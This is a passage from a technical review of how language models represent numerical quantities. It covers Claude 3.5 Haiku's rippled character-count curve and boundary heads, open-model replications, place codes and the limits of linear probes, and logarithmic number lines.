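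- Var(θ) = 1.851
- Var(sin θ) = 0.606 and Var(sin 2θ) = 0.500
- Cov(sin θ, sin 2θ) = 0.100
- Cov(θ, sin θ) = 1.007 and Cov(θ, sin 2θ) = −0.106

Solving the two regression equations gives weights of 1.755 and −0.563, and

R² = (1.755 × 1.007 + 0.563 × 0.106) / 1.851 ≈ 0.987.

This is almost exactly Haiku's figure, although the formula is an illustration, not a fit to Haiku's activations. The probe direction accounts for only 29% of the centroids' variance. For three quarters of a plain circle, R² is 0.90 and the probe direction accounts for 67% of the variance. The extra bends make the path less straight but the probe more accurate, because the regression can use the added wave to correct the first.

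Ripples can arise without projection from a larger space. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted the six nearest on either side in the sequence and repelled all others. The points settled into a rippled curve whose similarity table had two rings. The curve bent more when the zone of attraction was narrower or the space had more dimensions. In three dimensions, it resembled the seam of a baseball.

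The paper calls rippled curves optimal, which for the circle means that they approximate a chosen pattern of similarities as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The calculation doesn't show that training drives a model towards that pattern, and PCA tends to produce sinusoidal components from many kinds of smooth data. The account does fit one observation in Haiku. From layer 0 to layer 3, the central peak sharpens and the outer rings rise, as one would expect if the model were refining its estimate within a limited number of dimensions.

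### Resolution and the length of vectors

A curve lets a model keep many values apart without very long vectors. If neighbouring counts must be a distance δ apart to stand out from the noise, then on a ray from the origin the count n lies at distance nδ, and the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. But a transformer rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it, which moves all points on a ray to the same place. Even a line that misses the origin covers at most half a circle after rescaling, and all 150 counts must fit within it.

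With the same spacing δ, an arc spanning three quarters of a circle needs a radius of only about 32δ. On three quarters of the five-dimensional curve above, every point is about 22δ from the origin. The count vectors then all have the same length, so rescaling them keeps the distances between them in proportion.

Bending the curve can help a model separate nearby counts, but after layer 1 Haiku has realised only part of this gain. The classifier's error at that depth is 5 characters, so Haiku does not yet reliably separate 41 from 42.

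The curve also makes it easier to compare two quantities. To detect the end of a line, the model must compare the count i with the line width k. A linear map can only scale or shift a one-dimensional code, and the dot product of two such codes is proportional to ik. This product grows with both numbers and does not peak when they are close.

That argument is slightly too strong, because a model with a spare constant coordinate could compute the difference k − i from straight codes. But this difference changes steadily as the line fills up, so it can't single out a chosen gap. A score that peaks at a gap of five characters, such as −(k − i − 5)², contains the square of i. The model would need both i and i² as coordinates, and the points (i, i²) lie on a curve.

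### Boundary heads

An attention head compares vectors to select which tokens it copies from. It multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to form a query, and each earlier token's activation by another matrix to form a key. It then attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In line breaking, the current token's activation encodes the character count and the earlier newline tokens' activations encode the line width, so a head can compare the two directly.

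Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that detect when the character count is approaching the line width, and named them boundary heads. They trained classifiers for line width, as they had for character count, and compared the weight vectors of the two sets. In the residual stream, the vectors for count i and width k are most similar when i = k, with a cosine of only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices raise the maximum to about 1 and shift it to where the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

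The head's matrices therefore rotate the count curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single circle shows why one rotation is enough for all widths. Let the count i sit at (cos ωi, sin ωi), where ω is the angle per character, and let widths use the same circle. A rotation by 5ω moves every count to the position of i + 5. Its dot product with the width k is

cos(ω(i + 5 − k)),

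which is largest when exactly five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 140 characters wide. On the five-dimensional curve, the head has to turn the faster circle by twice the angle.

Haiku's curve and the Fourier construction each have a linear map that slides them along themselves, but the curves from the particle simulation generally do not. Gurnee and colleagues tested how close Haiku's curve is to a sum of Fourier waves, and found that the waves explain at most ten percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components. Some loss is expected because the waves assume even spacing, while the model represents larger counts more coarsely.

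The ripples also create weaker matches at the wrong distances. The softmax function, which converts the dot products into attention weights, suppresses most of these matches by weighting the largest score much more heavily.

A single boundary head's output does not determine how many characters remain. The output rises and falls as the end of the line approaches, so it can be nearly the same at two distances, such as 5 and 17 remaining characters for one of the heads. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 remaining characters and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15.

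Each head's output moves along nearly a straight line. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variance, and the distances are evenly spaced along this curve. Someone who probed only one head's output would find an almost one-dimensional code in which some distances overlap.

### Interventions on the curve

To test whether Haiku uses the subspace spanned by the centroids' leading principal components, Gurnee and colleagues removed that subspace from the activations at one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same dimension, this made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed them otherwise.

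They also changed the count that the model registers. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the activation a with

a − μ(42) + μ(c)

for a range of counts c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, with the count on the earlier token set six lower to keep the two consistent. Applying the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was sufficient to alter the model's line breaking.

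Both experiments act on the whole subspace, as the ablation of GPT-J's helix does, so they don't isolate the effect of the probe direction. The main evidence that Haiku uses the bends is that the boundary heads' weights rotate the curve in several dimensions.

Further experiments changed the text rather than the activations. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@", after which a line's content begins. Gurnee and colleagues inserted this marker into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads shifted some attention to the marker, and the model stopped favouring a newline, which it had predicted with a probability of 0.79.

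Of 180 different character pairs tested in the same way, most lowered the newline's probability somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs common in code, had a large effect, and these tended to draw the most attention away from the previous newline. The true count was the same throughout, so the errors must come from the way the model estimates it.

### Building the curve from nearly straight pieces

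Several heads together produce the count curve. In layer 0, each of the important heads adds a vector along roughly one fixed direction, and only the size of the vector changes with the count. Their sum is curved because the heads respond over different stretches of the line. Suppose one head's output grows over the first 50 characters and then stays level, while another's begins to grow at 50. The sum moves along the first head's direction until 50, then turns and moves along the second's. With more heads and overlapping stretches, these corners become a smooth bend.

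The heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens and correct for token length. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output favours counts from 5 to 20, roughly the length of three tokens. After that, its output favours a count of about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

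The combined output of five heads in layer 0 predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. These figures are not directly comparable with the linear probe's 0.985, because here the predicted count is the one whose classifier responds most strongly. The heads in layer 1 can build on the estimate from layer 0. Their individual outputs are already curved, and they bend the curve more sharply.

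Gurnee and colleagues do not establish how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. The estimate could be the length of the longest line or an average that favours recent ones.

### A nearly flat code for the final decision

At about 90% of its depth, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token much more simply. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations there for each value of the two quantities from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in subspaces at right angles, and both are only moderately curved.

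With codes of this kind, a single threshold determines whether the next token fits. If r characters remain and the next token has length n, an activation of exactly r·e₁ + n·e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, would have a dot product of r − n with e₁ − e₂. This is negative exactly when the token is too long.

The researchers derived such a boundary from the averages in three dimensions and applied it to real text. It separated places that need a newline from those that don't with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen newline case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one, and guessing gives 0.5. Some of the errors occur because the analysis used the length of the true next token, which Haiku can't always predict with certainty.

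The smaller range may explain why these codes can be so flat. Fifteen values spaced δ apart along a ray end at 15δ, less than the 22δ that the rippled curve needs for 150 values. A model can thus easily keep a small range of numbers close to a line, even if it bends a larger range into a curve.

### Attempts to find the curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in models they can inspect. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes for the character count at every layer of seven models. They then ran PCA on the centroids at the layer with the best probe.

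| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Centroid variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Models with accurate probes also have smooth curves on which the counts lie in order, and several of these curves resemble a helix. Their probes are less accurate than Haiku's, and the best layer is never among the first two, unlike in Haiku. Their curves are also simpler, since three components usually hold at least as much of the variance as six do in Haiku.

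Probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well these models break lines. Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m have nearly the same R², but they predict 36.1% and 63.8% of newlines correctly, respectively. Gemma-3-4B has an R² below 0.5, yet the Gemma-3 models score between 63.9% and 75.1%. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, reaches only 19.7%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

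The online version of the study, from the researchers' company, T-Tech, also reports that the curves in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B take about 155 characters to make one full turn in the first two components. This is close to the line width, but the match is hard to interpret. The models might adapt the curve to the line width, they might use a fixed period that happens to be similar, or PCA might be producing one slow wave over whatever range of counts it receives. Testing text wrapped at other widths would help distinguish these explanations. With a single width, the count and the number of characters remaining also always add up to about 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other.

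Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) adds interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. The best linear probe there is also at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. The top three principal components explain 96.8% of the variance of the centroids. The centroids form a helix, in which two components rotate as the count grows and the third rises almost steadily. Removing these three components made the model break lines much further from the correct width, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

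Todd and colleagues then tested whether a neater helix leads to better line breaks. Before any further training, the model's line breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small set of additional weights to pull the centroids at layer 5 towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The error fell to 7.3 characters. Training on the line breaks themselves reduced it to 4.6.

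The improvement does not come from the helix alone. Copying only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one brought the error no lower than 12.9. Training on line breaks also barely changed the helix. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the relevant coordinates before that training and 73% after it, compared with 93% after training on the shape. Copying activations from other small subspaces or from later layers recovered much of the gain. Llama's line breaking thus depends on the three components that contain the helix, but the helix's accuracy does not limit the model's performance.

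Both studies focus on the residual stream, so the evidence that attention heads rotate the curve still comes mainly from Haiku. Bassi and Tomar looked for similar rotations in three open models, using tasks other than line breaking. For each attention head, they compared the distances between centroids before and after multiplying the centroids by the head's query matrix. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so a head that preserves the shape scores 0.

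For indentation in Python code, the highest twist score in Qwen3-4B was 0.80, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma-2 models. Qwen's strongly twisting heads kept the indentation levels in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with counts. For the order of magnitude of numbers in text, Qwen's score was almost as high, at 0.72, but the heads scrambled the sequence of magnitudes. A high twist score can therefore reflect either a useful rotation or a distortion.

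For the depth of nested brackets, by contrast, more than 90% of the variance of the centroids lay along one component in the middle and later layers, and no head had a twist score above 0.13. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to the type of bracket, which already indicates much about the depth and leaves the heads less to compute. They describe the result as a replication of Haiku's curve, but centroids with that much variance along one component are closer to a straight line. In one of the models, most of that variance separates depth 0 from all the other depths, whose centroids are nearly identical.

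## Binned place codes and their exact linear readout

Haiku's character counts lie in order along their curve, with neighbouring counts close together, but a linear probe can recover a quantity almost perfectly without that structure. It can do so from a place code, a set of units that each respond to their own interval of values and together cover the whole range. In the simplest place code, all the intervals are equally far apart in activation space, so their geometry has no order.

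### One unit per bin

Let the value z be uniform between 0 and 1, and split this range into K equal bins. Unit k outputs 1 if z falls in the kth bin and 0 otherwise. With ten bins, the value 0.37 activates only the fourth unit. The code has only K different activation vectors, and each is √2 away from all the others, so the vector for bin 1 is as far from the vector for bin 2 as it is from the vector for bin 10.

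Now give each unit a weight equal to the centre of its bin, c_k = (k − ½)/K. Only one unit is active at a time, so the prediction is the centre of the bin that contains z. The error is uniform over a width of 1/K and has a variance of 1/(12K²). The variance of z is 1/12, so

R² = 1 − 1/K²,

which is 0.99 for ten bins.

To find the share of variance along the probe direction, first subtract ½ from every weight and add it to the probe's constant. This leaves the predictions unchanged because exactly one unit is always active, and a regression that penalises large weights would choose this version. The weights now average zero, which gives:

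- variance along the probe direction: the mean squared weight, ‖w‖²/K, divided by ‖w‖², or 1/K
- total variance: K units with a variance of (1/K)(1 − 1/K) each, or 1 − 1/K

The share is therefore (1/K)/(1 − 1/K) = 1/(K − 1), or 11% for ten bins.

| Bins | R² of the probe | Share of variance along the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.9996 | 2% |

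Finer bins make the probe more accurate and the code less like a line.

The calculation of the probe's share used only the fact that the weights average zero, so every direction with that property, including the first principal component, holds 1/(K − 1) of the variance. This code therefore has no main direction of variation. Dividing the probe's share by the first component's share still gives 1, which would normally mean that the probe had found the main direction, so only the low share of the first component shows that there isn't one.

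The same argument applies to any other order of the bins. If an experimenter assigns the ten bin centres to the bins at random, a probe can predict these scrambled values perfectly by using them as weights. Withholding a whole range of values from training would expose the problem, but testing on new inputs from the training range would not, because every such input falls in a bin that the training data covered. If the training data stop at 0.9, the tenth unit is never active during training, and a probe with a weight penalty leaves that unit's weight at zero. For a value of 0.95, the probe predicts 0.45, the mean of its training data. A probe trained on a representation that encodes the value along a straight line would predict about 0.95.

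### Overlapping units

Real tuning curves, which plot a unit's average activity against the value, usually overlap and have no sharp edges. Suppose each of the ten units now has a triangular tuning curve. Its activity is 1 at the centre of its old bin and falls in a straight line to 0 at the centres on either side. For a value between two neighbouring centres c_k and c_{k+1}, a distance g apart, the two active units have the activities

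t_k = (c_{k+1} − z)/g and t_{k+1} = (z − c_k)/g.

With the bin centres as weights, the prediction is

[c_k(c_{k+1} − z) + c_{k+1}(z − c_k)]/g = z(c_{k+1} − c_k)/g = z.

The readout is exact for every value from 0.05 to 0.95, the first and last centres. For example, the value 0.37 gives activities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the units centred on 0.35 and 0.45, so the readout is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.37. The gap g cancels out, so the centres need not be evenly spaced.

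The probe now has an R² of 1, but the activations follow a path that is far from straight. The path runs from one unit's axis to the next and turns by 120° at each centre. It is 9√2, or about 12.7, long, but its ends are only √2, or about 1.4, apart. The probe direction accounts for about 15% of the variance. Neighbouring values are close together, but values more than two centres apart activate no unit in common, so their cosine similarity is 0 however far apart they are.

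### Which functions a probe can read

Whether the tuning curves are bins, triangles or smooth curves, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of them plus a constant. It recovers z exactly when some choice of weights makes this sum equal to z throughout the range, that is, when the identity function lies in the span of the tuning curves and the constant. Otherwise, R² measures how closely the best weighted sum approximates z. Ten bins can produce any step function with ten steps, and the best fit to a straight ramp leaves 1% of the ramp's variance unexplained.

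Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, use this condition to explain why linear probes succeed. They assume that the model represents a quantity z by vectors of length 1 along a continuous path, and that other features interfere little because they lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If a linear projection of the path can give z itself, regression will approximately recover z. An arc is enough to meet this condition, since one coordinate can be proportional to z while a second keeps the length at 1.

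A longer, more winding path lets later layers read more functions linearly. To make every polynomial in z up to degree p linearly readable, Modell and colleagues use coordinates proportional to 1, z, z², up to z^p, plus one that keeps the vector's length constant, so the path winds through p + 2 dimensions. Their working hypothesis is that networks arrange activations so that many functions are linearly readable, because each layer begins with linear operations.

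The triangular code illustrates the benefit. If the activations lie along a straight line as z varies, a linear projection with a constant can read only functions of the form az + b. From the ten triangular units, it can also read a bump around any centre, or approximate z² with an error of at most 0.0025 by using the squared centres as weights. The network might need any of these functions, and an accurate probe for z establishes only that z is one of the functions that can be read linearly.

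A regression probe reads out a function chosen in advance. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) proposes a probe that learns both which functions can be read out and the weights that read them. When the researchers rotated the learned functions so that each was close to zero for most inputs, the functions for time separated the decades, and those for location separated many US states. A probe for the year alone would not have shown that decades are also linearly separable.

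### Ten features for the character count

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such a code for character count. Gurnee and colleagues found it with a crosscoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which in this case had 10 million features. Each feature has an encoder, which computes how active the feature is from a weighted sum and a threshold, and a decoder, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

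The search began with the word "called" at the end of the aluminum prompt. Two features were active there, one that responds to character counts of roughly 35 to 55 and one that responds to counts of roughly 45 to 65. The researchers averaged every feature's activity at each character count and found ten with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. For most counts, two or three of these features are active. Their ranges widen as the count grows, so the code is coarser for long lines than for short ones.

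These features and the curve from the previous section describe the same activations. If t_k(z) is the activity of feature k at count z and d_k is its decoder vector, the reconstructed activation is

t_1(z)d_1 + t_2(z)d_2 + … + t_10(z)d_10,

apart from a constant. As one feature fades and the next grows, this sum moves from one decoder vector towards the next and traces a curve. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream from the ten features alone and averaged the result at each count. The averages closely followed the centroid curve through all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. Position along the curve thus determines which features are active, and the features' activities determine the position.

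A linear probe on the residual stream can reproduce the exact readout of a triangular code only if the decoder vectors are suitably arranged. A probe with weight vector w gives feature k the weight w·d_k in its prediction, and these ten weights must match the ten centres, apart from a common constant. But the curve lies almost entirely in six dimensions, so the probe has only seven adjustable numbers, six weights and a constant, to meet ten conditions. Haiku's R² of 0.985 indicates that the decoder vectors are close to the required arrangement.

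A boundary head's computation is simpler to describe on the curve, where it is one rotation, than in terms of features, where each pairing of a count feature with a line-width feature has a separate interaction. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a complexity tax, but they found the curve through the features.

The crosscoder may have imposed the bins on a continuous curve. Modell and colleagues conjecture that training for sparse activity tends to place a dictionary's vectors along any such curve. If so, a larger dictionary might cut the curve into more pieces. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found very similar tuning curves, including the widening ranges, and they regard this division as in some sense canonical. They did see some splitting. Three features shared a range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, one preferred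 long lines and one preferred counts close to the end of the line. All of these dictionaries were trained for sparse activity, so their agreement is weaker evidence that Haiku itself divides the range into ten parts.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular place. The closest parallel is an animal moving along a straight track, with different cells firing in turn. The features' widening ranges also resemble how brains represent numbers. Unlike place cells, which are physically separate, the ten features overlap in about six dimensions of an activation. Bassi and Tomar describe similar families of features for bracket depth in two Gemma-2 models.

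### Random features and linear world models

Tuning curves can have the identity function in their span even when they are not neatly arranged. For example, suppose each of d units switches from 0 to 1 at an independent random threshold drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The fraction of active units estimates z with variance z(1 − z)/d. Averaged over z, this variance is 1/(6d), while z itself has variance 1/12. The expected R² is therefore 1 − 2/d, or 0.98 for 100 units, before the weights are fitted.

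Kutluozen and colleagues state the general result, which follows from earlier work on random features. If a target can be written as a weighted average over all the features that a random process might produce, then a sample of d such features approximates it with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With enough random features, a linear probe can therefore read out any such target as accurately as desired. This is why probes succeeded even on the untrained network in the first section.

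As a stricter standard than probe accuracy, they define a linear world model of a set of quantities as a representation of the form

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z̃ contains the quantities, rescaled to be uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and ε is uncorrelated with z̃. The variance of ε must be at most σ² times the variance contributed by Wz̃. The smaller σ² is, the more the quantities dominate the representation.

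Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics.

1. Reverse predictivity is the measure from the first section, the share of the activations' variance that the quantities explain. They divide it by a ceiling, the fraction held by the leading principal components, with one component for each independent quantity.
2. Spectral concentration measures how much of those leading components is a linear function of the quantities, with every component rescaled to the same variance.
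3. Transfer measures whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

A linear world model with a small σ² should score high on all three, so low scores rule one out, but high scores do not prove that one exists.

The ten-bin code shows why the ceiling needs care. Each unit's covariance with z is (c_k − ½)/K. Squaring these, dividing by the variance of z and adding them up gives an explained variance of (1 − 1/K²)/K. The total variance is 1 − 1/K, so reverse predictivity is

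(K + 1)/K² = 0.11.

The first principal component accounts for 1/9 of the variance, so this code reaches 99% of its ceiling even though its geometry has no order. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio alongside the raw value, which here corresponds to a σ² of about 8.

They first applied the diagnostics to the small networks from the first section, whose inputs encode points in a square. At a width of 1,024 units, linear probes had an R² of 1.000 on every network. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 in the untrained network, 0.78 after training to report the coordinates, and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty plausibly raises reverse predictivity because reading a quantity from a direction with little variance takes a large weight, so the penalty favors networks that give the quantity more variance.

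They then tested six pretrained vision transformers on the drawn scenes with twelve known positions. Each cell of the table gives the result for the trained model, then for an untrained copy. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained on one drawing style and tested on the other.

| Model | Probe R² | Reverse predictivity | Fraction of ceiling | Transfer correlation |
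|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

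Training adds structure. The positions explain at least seven times as much variance in the trained models as in the untrained ones, and spectral concentration rises from at most 0.04 to between 0.21 and 0.27. But the trained models are still far from linear world models. Reverse predictivity equals 1/(1 + σ²), so the variance that the positions don't linearly explain is about three to five times the variance that they do. Within the DINOv3 family, probes are more accurate on the larger models, but the positions explain a smaller share of those models' variance.

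Probe accuracy and reverse predictivity can rank two models in opposite orders. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the probe's R² was 0.42 for the trained DINOv3 base model and 0.16 for its untrained copy. Reverse predictivity was 0.09 for the trained model and 0.61 for the untrained one, whose activations barely varied outside one or two directions.

The researchers also applied the diagnostics to the raw pixels of the drawn scenes, reduced to 32 by 32. A linear probe on these pixels recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the trained networks. The bin calculation predicts this, because an image is itself a place code for position. Each pixel changes only when an object covers it, and a probe can weight the pixels by their location. The pixels also reached 0.42 of their ceiling, a larger fraction than any model in the table.

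Kutluozen and colleagues note that a quantity represented faithfully along a curve also scores low on these diagnostics. A quantity that shares the activations with a lot of other content scores low too, so the results for the six models count against linear world models of position but don't show that the positions lie on curves.

### Probes that work only nearby

If a quantity has a place code, a probe trained on one part of the range should fail on another, because different units are active there. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues report this kind of failure in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. They varied the distribution's mean, the quantity of interest, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions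 for the next number closely matched the distribution.

A linear classifier trained on all nine means identified the correct mean with 0.87 accuracy at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. Its weight vectors changed gradually with the mean, and the researchers could approximate the vector for 350 by interpolating between neighbouring vectors. They also trained a probe only to distinguish 300 from 350, then tested it on other neighbouring pairs, such as 400 and 450. Its accuracy was lower for pairs further from the training pair. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the representation is curved and that a single global direction has limited validity.

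The classifier's threshold affects how strongly this result supports curvature. On a straight line, a classifier with its threshold at 325 would assign both 400 and 450 to the upper class and be right only half the time. Moving the threshold to 425 would let the same direction separate the pair perfectly. In a code with one unit per mean, no threshold would work, because the probe uses only the units for 300 and 350, which are inactive for both 400 and 450. A transfer test can therefore distinguish a line from a place code only if the experimenter refits the threshold for each pair.

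Their steering experiment doesn't depend on a threshold. They moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. When the mean of the model's predictions reached 500, the predictions were much too spread out. Moving the activations along a smooth curve through the centroids kept the spread closer to 100. The straight line passes through activations that correspond to none of the distributions in the experiment, as expected if the centroids lie on a curve.

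### Magnitude directions by definition

One could reply that a direction that decodes the value is a magnitude direction by definition. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to this usage. It trains probes to recover object positions from a language model's activations. It takes high accuracy from a linear probe to suggest linear encoding, and a much better score from a non-linear probe to indicate a non-linear representation.

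The ten-bin code passes both parts of this test. The linear probe has an R² of 0.99, and no non-linear probe can do better, because all values in a bin produce the same activation. The lack of a gap shows that the linear probe has extracted everything the code contains about z, but not how the code is arranged.

A decoding direction is still useful because it lets an observer monitor the value or compare two inputs. It also shows that the value is available to the network, since a neuron in the next layer could compute the same weighted sum. The shape of the centroid curve may not matter to someone who only wants to read the quantity.

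But the name then no longer distinguishes magnitude from anything else a linear probe can read from the code. The ten bins have an equally good direction for any scrambled order of their centres, and the triangular units have nearly as good a direction for z². The definition also does not imply that similar values have similar activations, that a probe will work on values outside its training range, or that the network uses the direction.

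It also gives up the idea that moving an activation along the direction turns one value into another. Suppose an experimenter wants to change a value in the third of ten bins (centre 0.25) into one in the eighth (centre 0.75), so the probe's prediction has to rise by 0.5. With the centred weights, ‖w‖² is 0.825, so the experimenter adds (0.5/0.825)w, or about 0.61w. The probe now predicts 0.75, but the third unit is still at 0.85, the eighth has risen only to 0.15, and the first has fallen to −0.27, which no real input produces. A later layer that responds to the most active unit would still respond to the third bin.

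## Straight number lines with unequal spacing

A linear probe fits well on the helices, rippled curves and place codes described above, even though their centroids don't lie on a straight line. Conversely, if the centroids lie on a straight line but crowd together towards one end, a linear probe for the value fits badly, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the line bends.

### A logarithmic line

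If the activation for the value z is h = v·log z, with a fixed direction v and no noise, the centroids lie on one line in the right order, so the representation has the shape of a single magnitude direction. Equal ratios between values correspond to equal distances along the line, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If the values run from 1 to 100, all those above 10 share half the line.

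Every linear readout of h has the form a·log z + b. The best R² for z is therefore the squared correlation between z and log z, whatever the base of the logarithm. For z uniform between 1 and 100, integration with natural logarithms gives:

- Var(z) = 99²/12 = 816.75, around a mean of 50.5
- mean of ln z = (100 ln 100 − 99)/99 = 3.6517
- mean of (ln z)² = (100 (ln 100)² − 200 ln 100 + 198)/99 = 14.1184, so Var(ln z) = 0.7836
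- mean of z ln z = (5000 ln 100 − 2499.75)/99 = 207.33, so Cov(z, ln z) = 22.92

Hence

R² = 22.92² / (816.75 × 0.7836) ≈ 0.82.

For a straight number line with unequal spacing, R² is 0.80 when only the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are used. The half circle from the first section reaches 0.986, so R² is higher for a curve than for a true single direction.

The best probe predicts −56 for a true value of 1, about 50 for 38, and 78 for 100. On a scatterplot of predicted against true values, the points form a strongly bowed arc, which is confusing because the activations lie exactly on a straight line.

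The misfit depends on the range of numbers the experimenter chooses. If the largest value is only twice the smallest, the logarithm is almost linear in z and R² is 0.992. As the range widens, R² falls towards 0.75.

### Telling spacing from bending

Training the probe to predict log z instead of z raises R² to 1. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and trained regressions on its layer-18 activations to predict the difference between the two lengths. The regressions predicted the difference between the logarithms much more accurately than the difference in metres.

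However, a better fit on another scale doesn't prove that the centroids lie on a straight line. On the half circle, sin θ increases with θ, and a probe trained to predict sin θ also has an R² of 1. An analyst who tries enough increasing functions of the value will find a good fit for many curves.

The rank of the centroids after subtracting their mean, which is the number of dimensions they then span, distinguishes a straight line with uneven spacing from a half circle. For μ(z) = μ0 + g(z)v, every difference from the mean is a multiple of v, so the rank is 1 however uneven the spacing. For the half circle, the rank is 2. Without the subtraction, a straight line that misses the origin also has rank 2. Noise in real centroids raises the exact rank, so in practice analysts measure the share of variance along the first principal component, which is 100% for the logarithmic line and 84% for the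 half circle.

A second test is to project the centroids onto two directions and compare the ratio of one gap to the next in each projection. Projecting a straight line onto any direction multiplies all its distances by the same factor, so if the ratios differ, the centroids can't all lie on one line.

### Linear or logarithmic

Researchers disagree about how numbers are spaced in language models' representations. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, 1,000 for each length. Linear probes recovered the numbers with high R² at every layer. MLP probes, which are non-linear networks, had 256 hidden units and showed no clear advantage. The researchers concluded that the models encode the value of numbers linearly, or nearly so.

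All their probes predicted log₂ z, because the raw values covered too wide a range for stable regression. The word "linearly" in the title therefore describes the readout. A linear probe for log₂ z should succeed if the number line is logarithmic.

With this selection of numbers, a probe can score well by detecting length alone. In base-10 logarithms, the nine lengths have a variance of (9² − 1)/12 = 6.67, while numbers of the same length vary by only 0.065 around their mean. A probe that outputs one prediction per length has

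R² = 6.67 / (6.67 + 0.065) ≈ 0.99,

though its typical error is a factor of 1.8. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions did form horizontal bands, one for each length, and by layer 10 they followed the values closely. Zhu and colleagues also counted how many predictions came within 1% of the true number, and the share was below half at every layer. For half of the predictions to be that close, assuming normally distributed errors, R² would have to be about 0.99999.

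The lack of a gap between linear and MLP probes can't settle the shape either, as with the ten-bin code in the previous section.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) argued that the spacing is compressed, based on six open models. They sampled numbers near powers of ten, had each model repeat a number after three examples, and projected the activations onto one direction. They then fitted a ratio β between successive gaps along this line. A β of 1 means that the powers of ten are equally spaced and the scale is logarithmic, while a β of 10 means that the scale is linear.

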